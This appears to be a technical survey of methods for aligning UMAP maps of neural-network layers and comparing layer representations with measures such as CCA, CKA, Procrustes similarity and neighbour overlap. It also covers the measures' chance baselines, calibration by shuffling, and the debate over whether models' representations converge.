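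*Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same solution to translate between networks and calls Q a rotation matrix, but the condition QᵀQ = I also allows reflections. Reflections are harmless for UMAP maps, because whether UMAP produces a map or its mirror image is as arbitrary as the map's orientation. In three or more dimensions, every two-dimensional view of a mirrored point cloud is also a view of the original. To get a pure rotation when the solution is a reflection, one can reverse the sign of the column of U that belongs to the smallest σ.

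Q keeps all distances and angles within the map, so the alignment cannot create a cluster or split one. An unrestricted linear transformation would match X to Y at least as closely, but it could stretch X and make the two layers look more alike than they are.

### Why align maps and not activations

The matrix XᵀY has as many rows and columns as the representation has dimensions, and the computation needed to decompose it grows with the cube of that number. For the 40,768 neurons of GoogLeNet's late block, the decomposition would take about 20 billion times as much computation as for a 15-dimensional map. Li and Scheidegger therefore align the maps. This also lets them align layers of unequal widths, because every map has 15 columns.

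The drawback is that any error in the maps carries over into the alignment. McInnes and colleagues note that maps made by random methods such as UMAP never match perfectly, even with unlimited data. Some mismatch would therefore remain after the best rotation even if two layers were identical.

If a layer is narrow enough, aligning its activations directly avoids this. For example, averaging each filter of ResNet-50's last block over its 7 × 7 grid leaves 2,048 values per image, which an ordinary computer can handle. In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, Saha, He and Khosla (2026) rotate the representations of many models into one shared space without using UMAP. They pad the narrower representations with columns of zeros so that all have the same width, then average the representations to make a template. They rotate each representation to fit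 the template, recompute the average, and repeat until it stops changing much.

Aligning maps to a shared template also avoids an inconsistency that can arise when aligning them in pairs. If a viewer turns map B to fit A and then C to fit B, C can end up oriented differently than if the viewer had fitted it to A directly.

Saha and colleagues tested the rotations on 5,000 images that they had not used to find them, with 21 image classifiers ranging from AlexNet to recent transformers. They took an image's position in one model and checked whether the nearest point from another model belonged to the same image. For ResNet-50 it did 87% of the time, compared with 0.02% for guessing. Different architectures evidently arrange images similarly enough that a rotation can match most of them. But the average correlation between ResNet-50's coordinates in the shared space and those of the other models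 was only 0.53. Retrieval can succeed without an exact match because an image only has to land closer to its counterpart than to the 4,999 other images.

### Moving between layers and comparing two models

When a user of UMAP Tour switches from layer Y to layer X, the viewer first turns X to fit Y. It then moves every point in a straight line from its old position to its new one:

X(s) = (1 − s)Y + sXQ, as s goes from 0 to 1

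The Grand Tour rotates and projects these in-between positions like any others. The user can pick out a few images and follow them to the next layer without having to find them again.

Leaving out the alignment would add movement unrelated to the network. In the four-point example, point A starts about 2.24 from the origin and is only 1.58 away halfway through the move. The whole cloud shrinks to 71% of its size and then grows back, although X and Y differ only by a quarter turn. With a half turn, every point would pass through the origin. A viewer could easily mistake this shrinking for a layer squeezing its inputs together.

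Even after alignment, the in-between positions in an animation are not the activations of any layer. The animation can show a group of dogs crossing a group of trucks even though the network never mixed them. *dtour*, the tour viewer from 2026, uses similar animations to move between maps and marks the in-between frames with visual cues so that users do not mistake them for real maps.

The alignment can also make images that did not move appear to move. Suppose points B and C stay still from one layer to the next, and only A and D turn by 90 degrees. The best rotation is then 45 degrees, and after it all four points seem to have moved equally far. The effect is much weaker when only a small share of the images moves. Still, an image that has different neighbours in the next layer is better evidence of a change than one that only moves across the screen.

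To compare two models, UMAP Tour shows Y and XQ side by side. Both views go through the same Grand Tour, and when the user drags points in one view, the other turns with it. Below them, a grid shows a similarity score for every pair of layers, and clicking a cell opens that pair. If the two models arrange the images alike, the same groups appear in roughly the same places in both views. Users can also see when a group appears in only one view, but they have to spot it themselves.

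### Aligning layers by their weights

Li and Scheidegger's earlier method, described in *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, needs no fitting to data. A fully connected layer multiplies its input X by a weight matrix W before applying its non-linear function. The singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ gives XW = XUΣVᵀ. Because the Grand Tour continually rotates the points, it can show XU in place of X and XUΣ in place of XW. The transition from XU to XUΣ only stretches the points along each axis.

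This makes the movement on the screen easy to interpret, because any stretching comes from the layer's weights. It also makes the alignment independent of the probe set. Procrustes alignment of the activations gives the same answer when the inputs vary equally in all directions, because XᵀX is then a multiple of the identity matrix, so XᵀY = XᵀXW is a multiple of W and has the same U and V.

However, the method works only for layers connected by a linear step. Convolutions are linear too, but writing one out as a full matrix takes a lot of memory, and Li, Zhao and Scheidegger did this only for small networks. They left networks with branches to future research, so the method as they presented it does not handle the Inception blocks of GoogLeNet or the skip connections of ResNet-50. It also cannot compare two separately trained networks, since no weights connect them.

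Both this method and Procrustes alignment are designed to hide rotations. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger argue that rotations matter much less than stretching and non-linear steps, which is reasonable for studying which inputs a layer groups together. But a rotation changes which activations are negative, and many layers then replace every negative activation with zero. A layer that appears to do nothing in the viewer may therefore change the result of the next step.

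### Tying the maps together while fitting them

umap-learn's *How to use AlignedUMAP*, part of the documentation for the standard UMAP software, lists three ways to make maps comparable. A user can fit them separately and rotate one afterwards, as UMAP Tour does, or start the second map from the positions in the first. AlignedUMAP takes the third route. It fits all the maps together and adds a penalty when the same input lies in different places in neighbouring maps, which umap-learn says generally gives better alignment.

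*NeuroMapper* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses AlignedUMAP to follow a ResNet-50 as it trains on CIFAR-10. Its viewer shows how four blocks of the network represent 10,000 images, with a slider for moving through the epochs. In the last of these blocks, a well-trained model separated the classes clearly, while an overfitted model also split single classes into several groups. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the overfitted model may distinguish too finely between images of the same class. This is only one example, and the extra groups may be an artifact of UMAP.

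The main risk with AlignedUMAP is that the penalty smooths away a real change. The umap-learn documentation warns that setting the penalty's strength high keeps points in place but lowers the quality of each map. In the MNIST network that suddenly learned to recognise the digit 1 at epoch 14, a strong penalty could hold the 1s back or spread their move over several epochs. Procrustes alignment avoids this problem because it cannot change the distances within a map, but it leaves in all the random differences between two fits. Running AlignedUMAP with both a weak and a strong penalty would help show which movements depend on the setting.

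*dtour* combines the other two approaches, starting each map from the previous one and then rotating it to fit. Its developers used it to compare how four language models arranged three million research papers by title and abstract. The broad layout of topics was similar in all four. One model put about 1,200 papers, roughly 84% of them on physics education, in a compact cluster, while the other three scattered them across the map. The developers suggest that this model grouped the papers by writing style rather than topic.

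The mapping method can also cause a difference like this. On a map of clothing photographs, the same developers found a tight cluster of 96 short trousers, far from the other trousers. When they changed the method's balance between attraction and repulsion, the cluster spread out, although the data were the same.

### Guided tours along class directions

A guided tour moves between views chosen for a reason rather than at random. In *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, Hoyt and Owen (2021) used class labels to choose the views. For each class, they found the direction in the activations along which its images varied most. Any two of these directions define a flat view, such as "car versus truck", and the tour turns smoothly from one view to the next. Because the projections are linear, they avoid UMAP's distortions. The labels are the same for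 every network, so each network has its own car-versus-truck view, and these views can be compared without first fitting a rotation.

Hoyt and Owen tried this on a 15-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on photographs of clothing. Tours through random views showed the classes as comet-shaped groups pointing away from a common core, but showed little about how the classes were related. The chosen views showed that the car and truck groups pointed more than 90 degrees apart in two later layers of the CIFAR-10 network, as if the network represented these hard-to-separate classes as opposites. They also showed that bags formed two groups pointing in opposite directions in one layer of the ResNet-50. A separate analysis of the same network found that purses with raised handles differed from clutches and satchels, a distinction that faded in the final layers.

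The comet shapes also appeared earlier in the ResNet-50, about a quarter of the way through, compared with about halfway in the other network. This is weak evidence of a difference between the two architectures, because the networks were trained on different images and the ResNet-50 started from weights already trained on ImageNet.

A guided tour can show only what lies along the chosen directions. Hoyt and Owen chose directions that describe how images vary within a class, which can miss differences between the class averages. They acknowledge that other reasonable choices might reveal other patterns. A group without a label, such as photographs that happen to include people, has no direction of its own. The approach is also harder to use with many classes. Ten classes give 45 pairs, while ImageNet's 1,000 categories give 499,500, so a user would have to know beforehand which categories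 to compare.

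## Measuring how similar two layers are

Even after the best rotation, the points of two layers rarely coincide. UMAP Tour calculates the score it shows for every pair of layers from the remaining mismatch. Other layer similarity measures skip the rotation and compare correlations, tables of distances or lists of neighbours. Two measures can give very different results for the same pair of layers, mostly because they ignore different properties of the layers.

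In the formulas below, X and Y are the activation matrices, or the maps, of two layers for the same n inputs. Both are centred, so each column has a mean of zero. ‖X‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and ‖X‖* is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values.

A small example makes the measures easier to compare. Let X place four inputs at the corners of a square, (±1, ±1), and let Y place the same inputs at the matching corners of a rectangle, (±2, ±1). The layers differ only in that Y's first neuron responds twice as strongly. Then

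XᵀX = [[4, 0], [0, 4]], YᵀY = [[16, 0], [0, 4]], XᵀY = [[8, 0], [0, 4]]

### Canonical correlations

CCA finds a weighted sum of X's neurons and a weighted sum of Y's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. Their correlation is ρ₁. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, whose correlation is ρ₂, and so on until the narrower layer, with p neurons, has no directions left. The score is usually the average correlation:

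CCA(X, Y) = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p = ‖QₓᵀQᵧ‖* / p

Here Qₓ and Qᵧ are "whitened" versions of X and Y. Their columns span the same space as the original columns but are uncorrelated and have length 1. Whitening discards how much a layer varies along each direction, which is why applying an invertible linear map to either layer doesn't change the CCA score. In the example, whitening turns the rectangle into a square, so the CCA score is a perfect 1 however long the rectangle is.

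SVCCA, introduced by Raghu and colleagues, applies CCA after dropping the weakest directions and keeping those that explain 99% of the variance. It still weights the remaining directions equally. Kornblith and colleagues tried other thresholds on their small convolutional networks, but SVCCA did not identify the corresponding layers at any of them.

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which Morcos and colleagues proposed in 2018, keeps all the directions but weights them:

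PWCCA(X, Y) = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

In this formula hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum of X's neurons, xⱼ is the column of neuron j, and ⟨·,·⟩ is their dot product. A direction gets more weight if it accounts for more of the neurons' activity. The weights come from X alone, so swapping X and Y can change the score. Rotating X can change it too, because the absolute values depend on the axes. Klabunde and colleagues also list PWCCA as sensitive to the order of the neurons, but this looks like a mistake, since reordering them only reorders the terms in the sum. Kornblith and colleagues showed that if you square each absolute value and each correlation, the formula gives the share of X's variance that a linear regression can predict from Y.

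All three versions have to decompose matrices with as many columns as the layer has neurons, which takes a lot of computation for early convolutional layers. Raghu and colleagues reduced this computation by using a Fourier transform, which rewrites each filter's grid of activations as a sum of waves. If the probe set includes every shifted copy of each image, and the network treats opposite edges of the image as joined, waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated, so CCA can process one frequency at a time. For 256 filters on a 56 × 56 grid, this replaces a covariance matrix of about 645 billion entries with 3,136 smaller ones with about 206 million entries in total.

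### Comparing tables of similarities

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2008, avoids matching neurons or directions. It measures how different each pair of inputs is within a layer and then correlates the two layers' lists of differences:

RSA(X, Y) = corr(d(X), d(Y))

Each list d has n(n − 1)/2 entries. Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared the inputs' activations by ordinary (Pearson) correlation and the two lists by rank correlation. Rotating a layer can change the correlations between inputs, because these depend on each input's average activation over the neurons. If RSA uses straight-line distances instead, rotation, reflection, shift and uniform scaling don't affect the result. With rank correlation between the lists, neither does any distortion that keeps the distances in the same order.

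In the example, the square's sides are all 2 long and its diagonals 2.83. The rectangle's sides are 2 and 4 and its diagonals 4.47. The rank correlation between the two lists is 0.866, but the ordinary correlation is 0.648, so an RSA score means little unless the researcher says which correlation it uses. RSA also takes a lot of computation for large probe sets. The 50,000 ImageNet validation images form 1.25 billion pairs, and computing a rank correlation requires sorting their distances.

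CKA compares dot products between inputs instead of distances. In its usual linear form, each layer gets a table of dot products, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two tables:

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Any corner of the square has dot products of 2, 0, 0 and −2 with itself, its two neighbours and the opposite corner. The matching corner of the rectangle has dot products of 5, 3, −3 and −5. The cosine between these two rows is 20 / √(8 × 68), or 0.857. Every corner has the same values, so the score for the whole tables is also 0.857. The second form of the formula, (8² + 4²) / (√32 × √272), gives the same result.

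CKA takes fairly little computation because a program can choose between the two forms. It can use the n × n tables when there are few inputs, and the smaller matrices of the second form when there are few neurons. Neither form needs a matrix decomposition. For all 50,000 images, each n × n table would have 2.5 billion entries, while a matrix in the second form would have only about 4 million for the last block of ResNet-50, averaged down to 2,048 values per image. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a non-linear version, which replaces the dot product with a function that falls off with distance, and found similar results in most experiments.

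RSA becomes linear CKA if it uses squared distances, removes the average of every row and column from each distance table, and compares the tables by their cosine. This is because the squared distance between inputs i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ, so removing the averages leaves −2K.

### Procrustes similarity

For centred maps, the best rotation Q makes the trace term in the Procrustes problem equal to the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. The smallest possible mismatch is therefore

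min ‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖*

This number depends on how large the activations are. Dividing X by ‖X‖ and Y by ‖Y‖ gives both layers a total size of 1, and the mismatch becomes 2 − 2s, where

s(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖* / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

The Procrustes similarity s is 1 if rotation, reflection and uniform scaling can turn one layer into the other, and 0 if no neuron in one layer correlates with any neuron in the other.

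Li and Scheidegger write the index differently, as

‖XᵀY‖* / √(‖XᵀX‖* ‖YᵀY‖*)

but the denominator is the same. XᵀX is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so its singular values are its eigenvalues, and they add up to its trace. Each diagonal entry of XᵀX is the sum of the squares in one column of X, so the trace is ‖X‖². The same holds for Y, and the denominator is √(‖X‖² ‖Y‖²) = ‖X‖ ‖Y‖. In the example, the index is (8 + 4) / √(8 × 20), or 0.949.

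Li and Scheidegger's formula does not centre X and Y, although their formula for CKA does. If both the square and the rectangle move 10 units to the right, the uncentred index rises from 0.949 to 0.995, because their shared offset from the origin outweighs their difference in shape. Centring X and Y first prevents shifts from affecting the score.

Most of the computation goes into XᵀY and its singular values. With n images and p neurons or coordinates, the work grows as np² + p³. For two 15-dimensional maps of 50,000 images, that is about 11 million multiplications, which a computer does in a fraction of a second.

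### An index with three names

Li and Scheidegger presented the index as a new similarity measure. They reached it by taking the formula for CKA and replacing each squared Frobenius norm with a nuclear norm. Kornblith and colleagues had already noted in 2019 how closely the Procrustes solution resembles the top of the CKA formula. The complete index had also appeared before, as the simplified form of a measure that Tang, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity of Neural Networks with Gradients*, called normalised Bures similarity:

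NBS(K, L) = tr((K^½ L K^½)^½) / √(tr K · tr L)

This formula uses the tables of similarities between inputs and involves no rotation, but Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) proved in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* that it always equals s for centred data. The table K determines a layer up to rotation and reflection, so many layers share the same table. The numerator of the Bures formula is the largest possible overlap between any layer with table K and any layer with table L, and Procrustes alignment finds the same maximum by rotating. The Procrustes version needs p × p matrices and the Bures version needs n × n matrices, so they suit different data. Harvey and colleagues also showed that s works for layers of unequal width, where it amounts to padding the narrower layer with columns of zeros.

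The third name comes from the statistics of shape, which studies what remains of a set of points after removing position, size and rotation. Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, applied it to neural networks, also allowing reflections. Their angular shape distance θ is the smallest angle between two centred layers over all rotations and reflections, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers. For centred data,

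s(X, Y) = cos θ(X, Y)

The square and the rectangle are about 18.4 degrees apart.

Unlike the score, the angle obeys the triangle inequality, so the angle between layers A and B is never more than the angle between A and C plus the angle between C and B. If A and B each score 0.949 against C, they are at most 36.9 degrees apart, and their score against each other is at least 0.8. Williams and colleagues wanted this guarantee for clustering large collections of networks. CCA, RSA and CKA do not satisfy the triangle inequality in their usual forms, but CCA does if the distance is defined as the angle whose cosine is the average canonical correlation.

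Williams and colleagues also connected the Procrustes and CCA scores by varying how much they whiten the layers before rotating them. No whitening gives Procrustes similarity and full whitening gives CCA. The square and the rectangle score 0.970 halfway between the two.

Applying the index to aligned UMAP maps was new in 2021. The rotation that aligns two maps for viewing also determines their similarity score, so a user who sees a low score can look at the maps to find the groups that don't match.

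### Shared neighbours

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses even less of the geometry. For each input i, it lists the k nearest inputs in each layer, N(X, i) and N(Y, i), and averages the share that appears in both lists:

M(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N(X, i) ∩ N(Y, i)| / k

A common variant, the Jaccard similarity, divides the number of shared inputs by the number that appear in at least one list. If two lists of 30 share 14 inputs, the overlap is 0.47 but the Jaccard similarity is 0.30.

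With straight-line distances, rotation, reflection, shift and uniform scaling do not change the overlap. The same is true of any other change that leaves the neighbour lists the same, such as moving two well-separated clusters further apart. The square and the rectangle score 1 with k = 2, because each corner's two nearest neighbours are the adjacent corners in both shapes. Stretching the rectangle further would not change the score, because its diagonals are always longer than its sides.

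You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, introduced a version that also takes distances into account. It gives each shared neighbour the weight

exp(−|log d(X) − log d(Y)| / τ)

where d(X) and d(Y) are the distances to that neighbour in the two layers, each divided by a typical large distance in its layer. A small τ demands close agreement, and a very large τ gives back the ordinary overlap. They also proposed a measure for large-scale structure. It joins all the inputs in each layer into the tree with the shortest total length and counts the share of links that the two trees have in common. When they compared vision and language models, requiring distances to agree lowered the scores substantially, both for neighbours and for trees. A high overlap is therefore poor evidence that two layers place their inputs at similar distances.

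Finding the neighbours takes most of the computation. An exact search compares every pair of inputs, but faster approximate methods exist, and UMAP already finds each image's neighbours before drawing a map. A viewer like UMAP Tour could save those neighbour lists and calculate the overlap with little extra computation, and the map's distortions would not affect the result.

### Why the scores differ

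| Measure | What it ignores | Main cost | Square and rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear map, shift | Whitening both layers and a decomposition | 1 |
| SVCCA | Rotation, reflection, shift, uniform scaling | As CCA, after finding the main directions | 1 |
| PWCCA | Reordering, shift, uniform scaling | As CCA | 1 |
| RSA (straight-line distances, rank correlation) | Rotation, reflection, shift, any change that keeps the order of distances | Computing and sorting n(n − 1)/2 distances | 0.866 |
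| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, shift, uniform scaling | Tables of n × n or p × p, no decomposition | 0.857 |
| Procrustes similarity (centred) | Rotation, reflection, shift, uniform scaling | One p × p decomposition | 0.949 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (k = 2) | Any change that keeps the lists of neighbours | Searching for neighbours | 1 |

CKA and Procrustes similarity are unaffected by the same changes but give different scores. In the example, XᵀY has singular values of 8 and 4. Procrustes similarity adds them, so the long direction of the rectangle contributes two thirds of the total. CKA adds their squares, 64 and 16, so the long direction contributes four fifths. Squaring gives dominant directions more weight, so a difference along them lowers CKA more than it lowers Procrustes similarity. CKA gives this rectangle the same score that Procrustes similarity would give a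 rectangle four times as long as it is wide.

If the layers agree on the dominant direction, CKA can be the higher of the two. Suppose two layers share one direction with a variance of 100, and each also has 100 weak directions with a variance of 1 that are uncorrelated with anything in the other layer. The shared direction accounts for half of each layer's variance. The three measures give very different results:

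- CCA averages one perfect correlation with 100 zeros and gives about 0.01.
- Procrustes similarity is 100 / 200, or 0.5.
- CKA is 100² / (100² + 100), or 0.99.

SVCCA helps little here, because keeping 99% of the variance still keeps 98 of the weak directions. Each of the three scores correctly measures something different: CCA gives the share of directions that match, Procrustes similarity gives the share of the variance that matches, and CKA mostly reflects whether the largest direction matches.

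Real layers can resemble this example. The CIFAR-10 networks that Kornblith and colleagues compared shared their largest directions of variation but not most of the smaller ones. In the last layer before the output, they shared about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. Much of the difference between the CKA and CCA scores for these networks therefore comes from how much weight each measure gives the small directions.

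Harvey and colleagues found that CKA and normalised Bures similarity can differ two- or threefold. The limits they proved on the difference are loose. For two maps that use all 15 dimensions, a CKA of 0.8 would allow a Procrustes similarity anywhere from 0.23 to 1. Comparing a CKA score from one paper with a Procrustes score from another therefore makes little sense. Even when two scores come from the same measure, judging whether they are high or low requires a chance baseline.

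The scores also depend on the sample of inputs. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, proved that no formula can give an unbiased estimate of CKA or the squared Procrustes distance from a random sample of inputs and neurons. They studied an alternative, which divides each layer's centred table of similarities by the layer's number of neurons and then measures the distance between the two tables. The square of this distance can be estimated without bias, but the distance changes when all of one layer's activations double, which CKA was designed to ignore.

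### Reading a grid of scores

Researchers usually display the scores as a heatmap, where each row and column is a layer and each cell's colour shows a score. When they compare a network with itself, the scores on the diagonal are 1, and a bright square along the diagonal marks a run of similar layers. When they compare two networks, a bright diagonal band suggests that the layers correspond in order.

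Some patterns in similarity heatmaps come from the similarity measure itself. Raghu and colleagues included batch normalisation layers, which rescale each neuron, in an SVCCA heatmap. These layers were almost perfectly similar to the layers just before them, because CCA ignores the rescaling. The scores were slightly below 1 only because rescaling changes which directions SVCCA keeps to account for 99% of the variance.

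The same invariance can hide a pattern. Kornblith and colleagues compared the layers of transformers just after an operation that multiplies each neuron by a learned constant. In the CKA heatmap, alternate layers resembled each other, forming a checkerboard that appeared consistently across networks. CCA gives the same scores before and after the multiplication, so its heatmap could not show the checkerboard.

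The choice of layers also affects the similarity pattern. In a 62-layer ResNet, Kornblith and colleagues found a grid pattern in which activations taken after the skip connections resembled one another, while those inside the blocks did not. When they plotted the two kinds separately, the remaining pattern was that layers working at the same image resolution were more similar. A heatmap that mixes the two kinds could make it look as if the network keeps changing its representation and then changing it back.

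### Do scores from maps match scores from activations?

Li and Scheidegger tested their index on four networks of different depths, built almost entirely from convolutional layers. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with the settings used by Kornblith and colleagues. For pairs of layers, they computed CKA from the original activations and Procrustes similarity from the 15-dimensional UMAP maps. The correlations between the two sets of scores were 0.949, 0.938, 0.895 and 0.962 for the four networks, and the heatmaps showed similar blocks.

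This is encouraging, since UMAP discards so much information about distances. At the lowest correlation, though, a straight line leaves about a fifth of the variation in one set of scores unexplained. A high correlation is also easier to reach than it may seem, because neighbouring layers tend to be more similar than distant ones, and any two measures that pick this up will correlate. Correlation also doesn't measure differences in level, so the map scores could all be 0.1 higher than the CKA scores without lowering the correlation.

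The test also changes both the measure and the data. Computing Procrustes similarity on the activations and CKA on the maps would show how much of the disagreement comes from UMAP and how much from the measure.

The test also does not establish how well the index works on large ImageNet networks such as GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The four networks tested were plain stacks of layers, without Inception blocks or skip connections, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes, while ImageNet has 1,000. Reducing the data to fifteen dimensions may lose more information in GoogLeNet's softmax layer, where UMAP's loss had not levelled off, than in a network with ten outputs. The paper's main text also reports no repeated UMAP runs, so it is unclear how much the correlations would vary by chance.

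### What randomness does to the invariances

Li and Scheidegger write that their index has the three properties Kornblith and colleagues wanted: it does not change under rotation or uniform scaling, but it can change under a general linear map. This is correct for two fixed matrices. If X becomes aXQ, with a > 0 and Q orthogonal, the numerator and denominator are both multiplied by a, so the score stays the same.

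But UMAP Tour applies the formula to maps, and two random UMAP runs on the same layer usually differ by more than a rotation. A layer mapped twice may therefore score below 1 against itself, whereas CKA computed directly from the activations would always give 1. Rotating the activations and mapping them again can also lower the score, even though UMAP's neighbour weights depend only on relative distances and would stay the same.

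The heatmap's diagonal does not show this problem if the viewer fits only one map per layer, because each diagonal cell then compares a map with itself. Using the same random seed for both runs would also bring the score back to 1, but only because both runs would make the same random choices.

Average pooling, applied before UMAP, breaks the invariance. CKA on the full activations does not change when a convolutional layer's neurons are shuffled across all filters and positions. Pooling averages neighbouring positions, so the same shuffle changes which activations are averaged together and therefore changes the map. In practice this matters less than the randomness, because real networks do not shuffle positions and swapping whole filters only reorders the pooled values.

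The map index also misses some changes that CKA detects. If one layer spreads its dog photographs ten times as widely as another but keeps them well away from everything else, the two maps may look almost the same and score close to 1, because UMAP's weights do not reflect spread. CKA on the activations would detect the difference, especially if the dog photographs accounted for most of the layer's variance.

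The effect of the randomness is easy to measure by mapping each layer several times with different seeds and scoring the maps against each other. These scores would show how high the index can realistically go. For example, a score of 0.91 between two different layers would suggest a real difference if repeated maps of the same GoogLeNet layer typically scored 0.99, but would be about as high as the method could be expected to give if they scored 0.93.

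## When a similarity score misleads

The bottom of a similarity scale needs checking as well as the top, because two unrelated layers rarely score 0. Their score, called the chance baseline, depends on the measure, the number of inputs and often the number of neurons.

### What unrelated layers score

Let X and Y be activation matrices with n inputs and d neurons each, whose entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Linear CKA divides ‖XᵀY‖² by ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖, and the average size of each part is easy to calculate.

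- XᵀY has d² entries. Each adds up n products of unrelated numbers, so its square averages n, and ‖XᵀY‖² averages nd².
- XᵀX has d diagonal entries, whose squares average n² + 2n, and d(d − 1) other entries, whose squares average n. Together they give ‖XᵀX‖² an average of nd(n + d + 1), and the same goes for YᵀY.

The score is therefore about

nd² / (nd(n + d + 1)) = d / (n + d + 1)

For 2,048 neurons and 1,024 inputs, that is 0.67. Each accidental correlation between two neurons is small, but there are over four million of them. (Centring the columns changes n to n − 1, which hardly matters here.)

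The baseline for neighbour overlap does not depend on layer width. If two layers are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in one layer has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being among its k neighbours in the other, where n is the number of inputs. With k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, the baseline is about 0.01.

With many more inputs than neurons, the Procrustes similarity score is about 0.85√(d/n). In this case XᵀY behaves like √n times a d × d table of independent normal numbers, whose singular values add up to about 0.85 d^(3/2) (0.85 is 8/(3π), rounded), and ‖X‖ and ‖Y‖ are each about √(nd). When neurons outnumber inputs, the score approaches 1 − n/(4d).

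| Independent Gaussian data | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity | Neighbour overlap (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 neurons, 1,024 inputs | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| 2,048 neurons, 50,000 inputs | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.0002 |
| 15 map coordinates, 50,000 inputs | 0.0003 | 0.015 | 0.0002 |
| 15 map coordinates, 50 inputs | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

UMAP Tour's scores for whole maps are therefore safe from this problem. The maps are not Gaussian clouds, but their shape makes little difference because the singular values of a 15 × 15 matrix add up to at most √15 times its Frobenius norm. This bound keeps the average chance score of any two centred maps of 50,000 images below 0.018. Comparing the maps on a single ImageNet category is riskier, as the last row shows, because the validation set has only 50 images per category.

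Real neurons are correlated with one another, so a real layer usually has a lower baseline than its width suggests. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average CKA after randomly re-pairing the inputs:

√(D(X) · D(Y)) / (n − 1)

D, the layer's effective dimension or participation ratio, is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the principal directions. A layer of 101 neurons with one direction of variance 100 and 100 directions of variance 1 has an effective dimension of about 4, so its baseline with 1,024 inputs is 0.004.

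### Picking the best of many layer pairs

Researchers often don't know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. This favours deep networks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that if the chance scores have a common average μ and a spread of about σ, the best of M pairs averages at most

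μ + Cσ√(log M)

for some constant C. Comparing the 22 weighted layers of GoogLeNet with the 50 of ResNet-50 gives 1,100 chances to find a high score.

Effective dimension, like the number of pairs, can distort the search. A layer with a much higher effective dimension than the rest also has a higher chance score, so the search tends to select it. Large models are usually both wider and deeper than small ones, so both effects can make a family of models appear to grow more alike with size.

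### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct any similarity measure by comparing the real score with scores from mismatched inputs.

1. Shuffle the rows of one activation matrix, so that one model's row for a dog may sit opposite the other model's row for a truck, and compute the score again. Repeat this many times. Their synthetic tests used 200 shuffles.
2. Sort the shuffled scores together with the real one, and take the value 95% of the way up as the critical value τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
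3. Rescale the real score s so that τ becomes 0 and a perfect score stays 1:

s_cal = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

Calibration changes a raw CKA of 0.75 to 0.24 if the threshold τ is 0.67, but to 0.74 if τ is 0.02. Unrelated layers get a calibrated score above 0 at most 5% of the time, provided that the inputs are interchangeable. Frames from the same video are not interchangeable, so they need a shuffle that preserves their grouping.

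When researchers report the best score among many layer pairs, they have to select from the shuffled scores in the same way. Gröger and colleagues apply one shuffle to all of a model's layers, recompute the score for every layer pair and keep the highest. Using the same shuffle preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers, whose chance scores tend to rise and fall together. In their tests with random data, calibrating each pair separately and then picking the best still gave inflated scores.

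### Do models converge as they grow?

In 2024, Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge towards a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. They gave vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and language models the captions. The ten nearest neighbours of a picture and those of its caption overlapped more when the language model was more capable.

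Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 204 model pairs, formed from 12 language models and 17 vision models. They took the score of the best layer pair for each model pair and correlated these scores with language-model capability. Calibration lowered this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but left it near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

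In September 2026, You and colleagues objected that this comparison changes two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They calibrated their own global measure that ignores distances, the overlap between two layers' shortest connecting trees, on the same number of model pairs. The tree score kept its upward trend and ranked the pairs almost exactly as neighbour overlap did (rank correlation 0.968). When they also required the distances to agree, the trend flattened at both scales. At a moderate setting, where a shared link gets about 39% credit if its two lengths differ by a tenth, 39% of the neighbour score and 35% of the tree score remained. They concluded that models converge on relations between inputs, both local and global, and much less on distances.

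The tree measure is less global than it looks because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the shortest tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In their comparison of 136 vision-language pairs, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The remaining links matched more often than expected by chance, but the researchers could not establish that these links matched more often in larger models.

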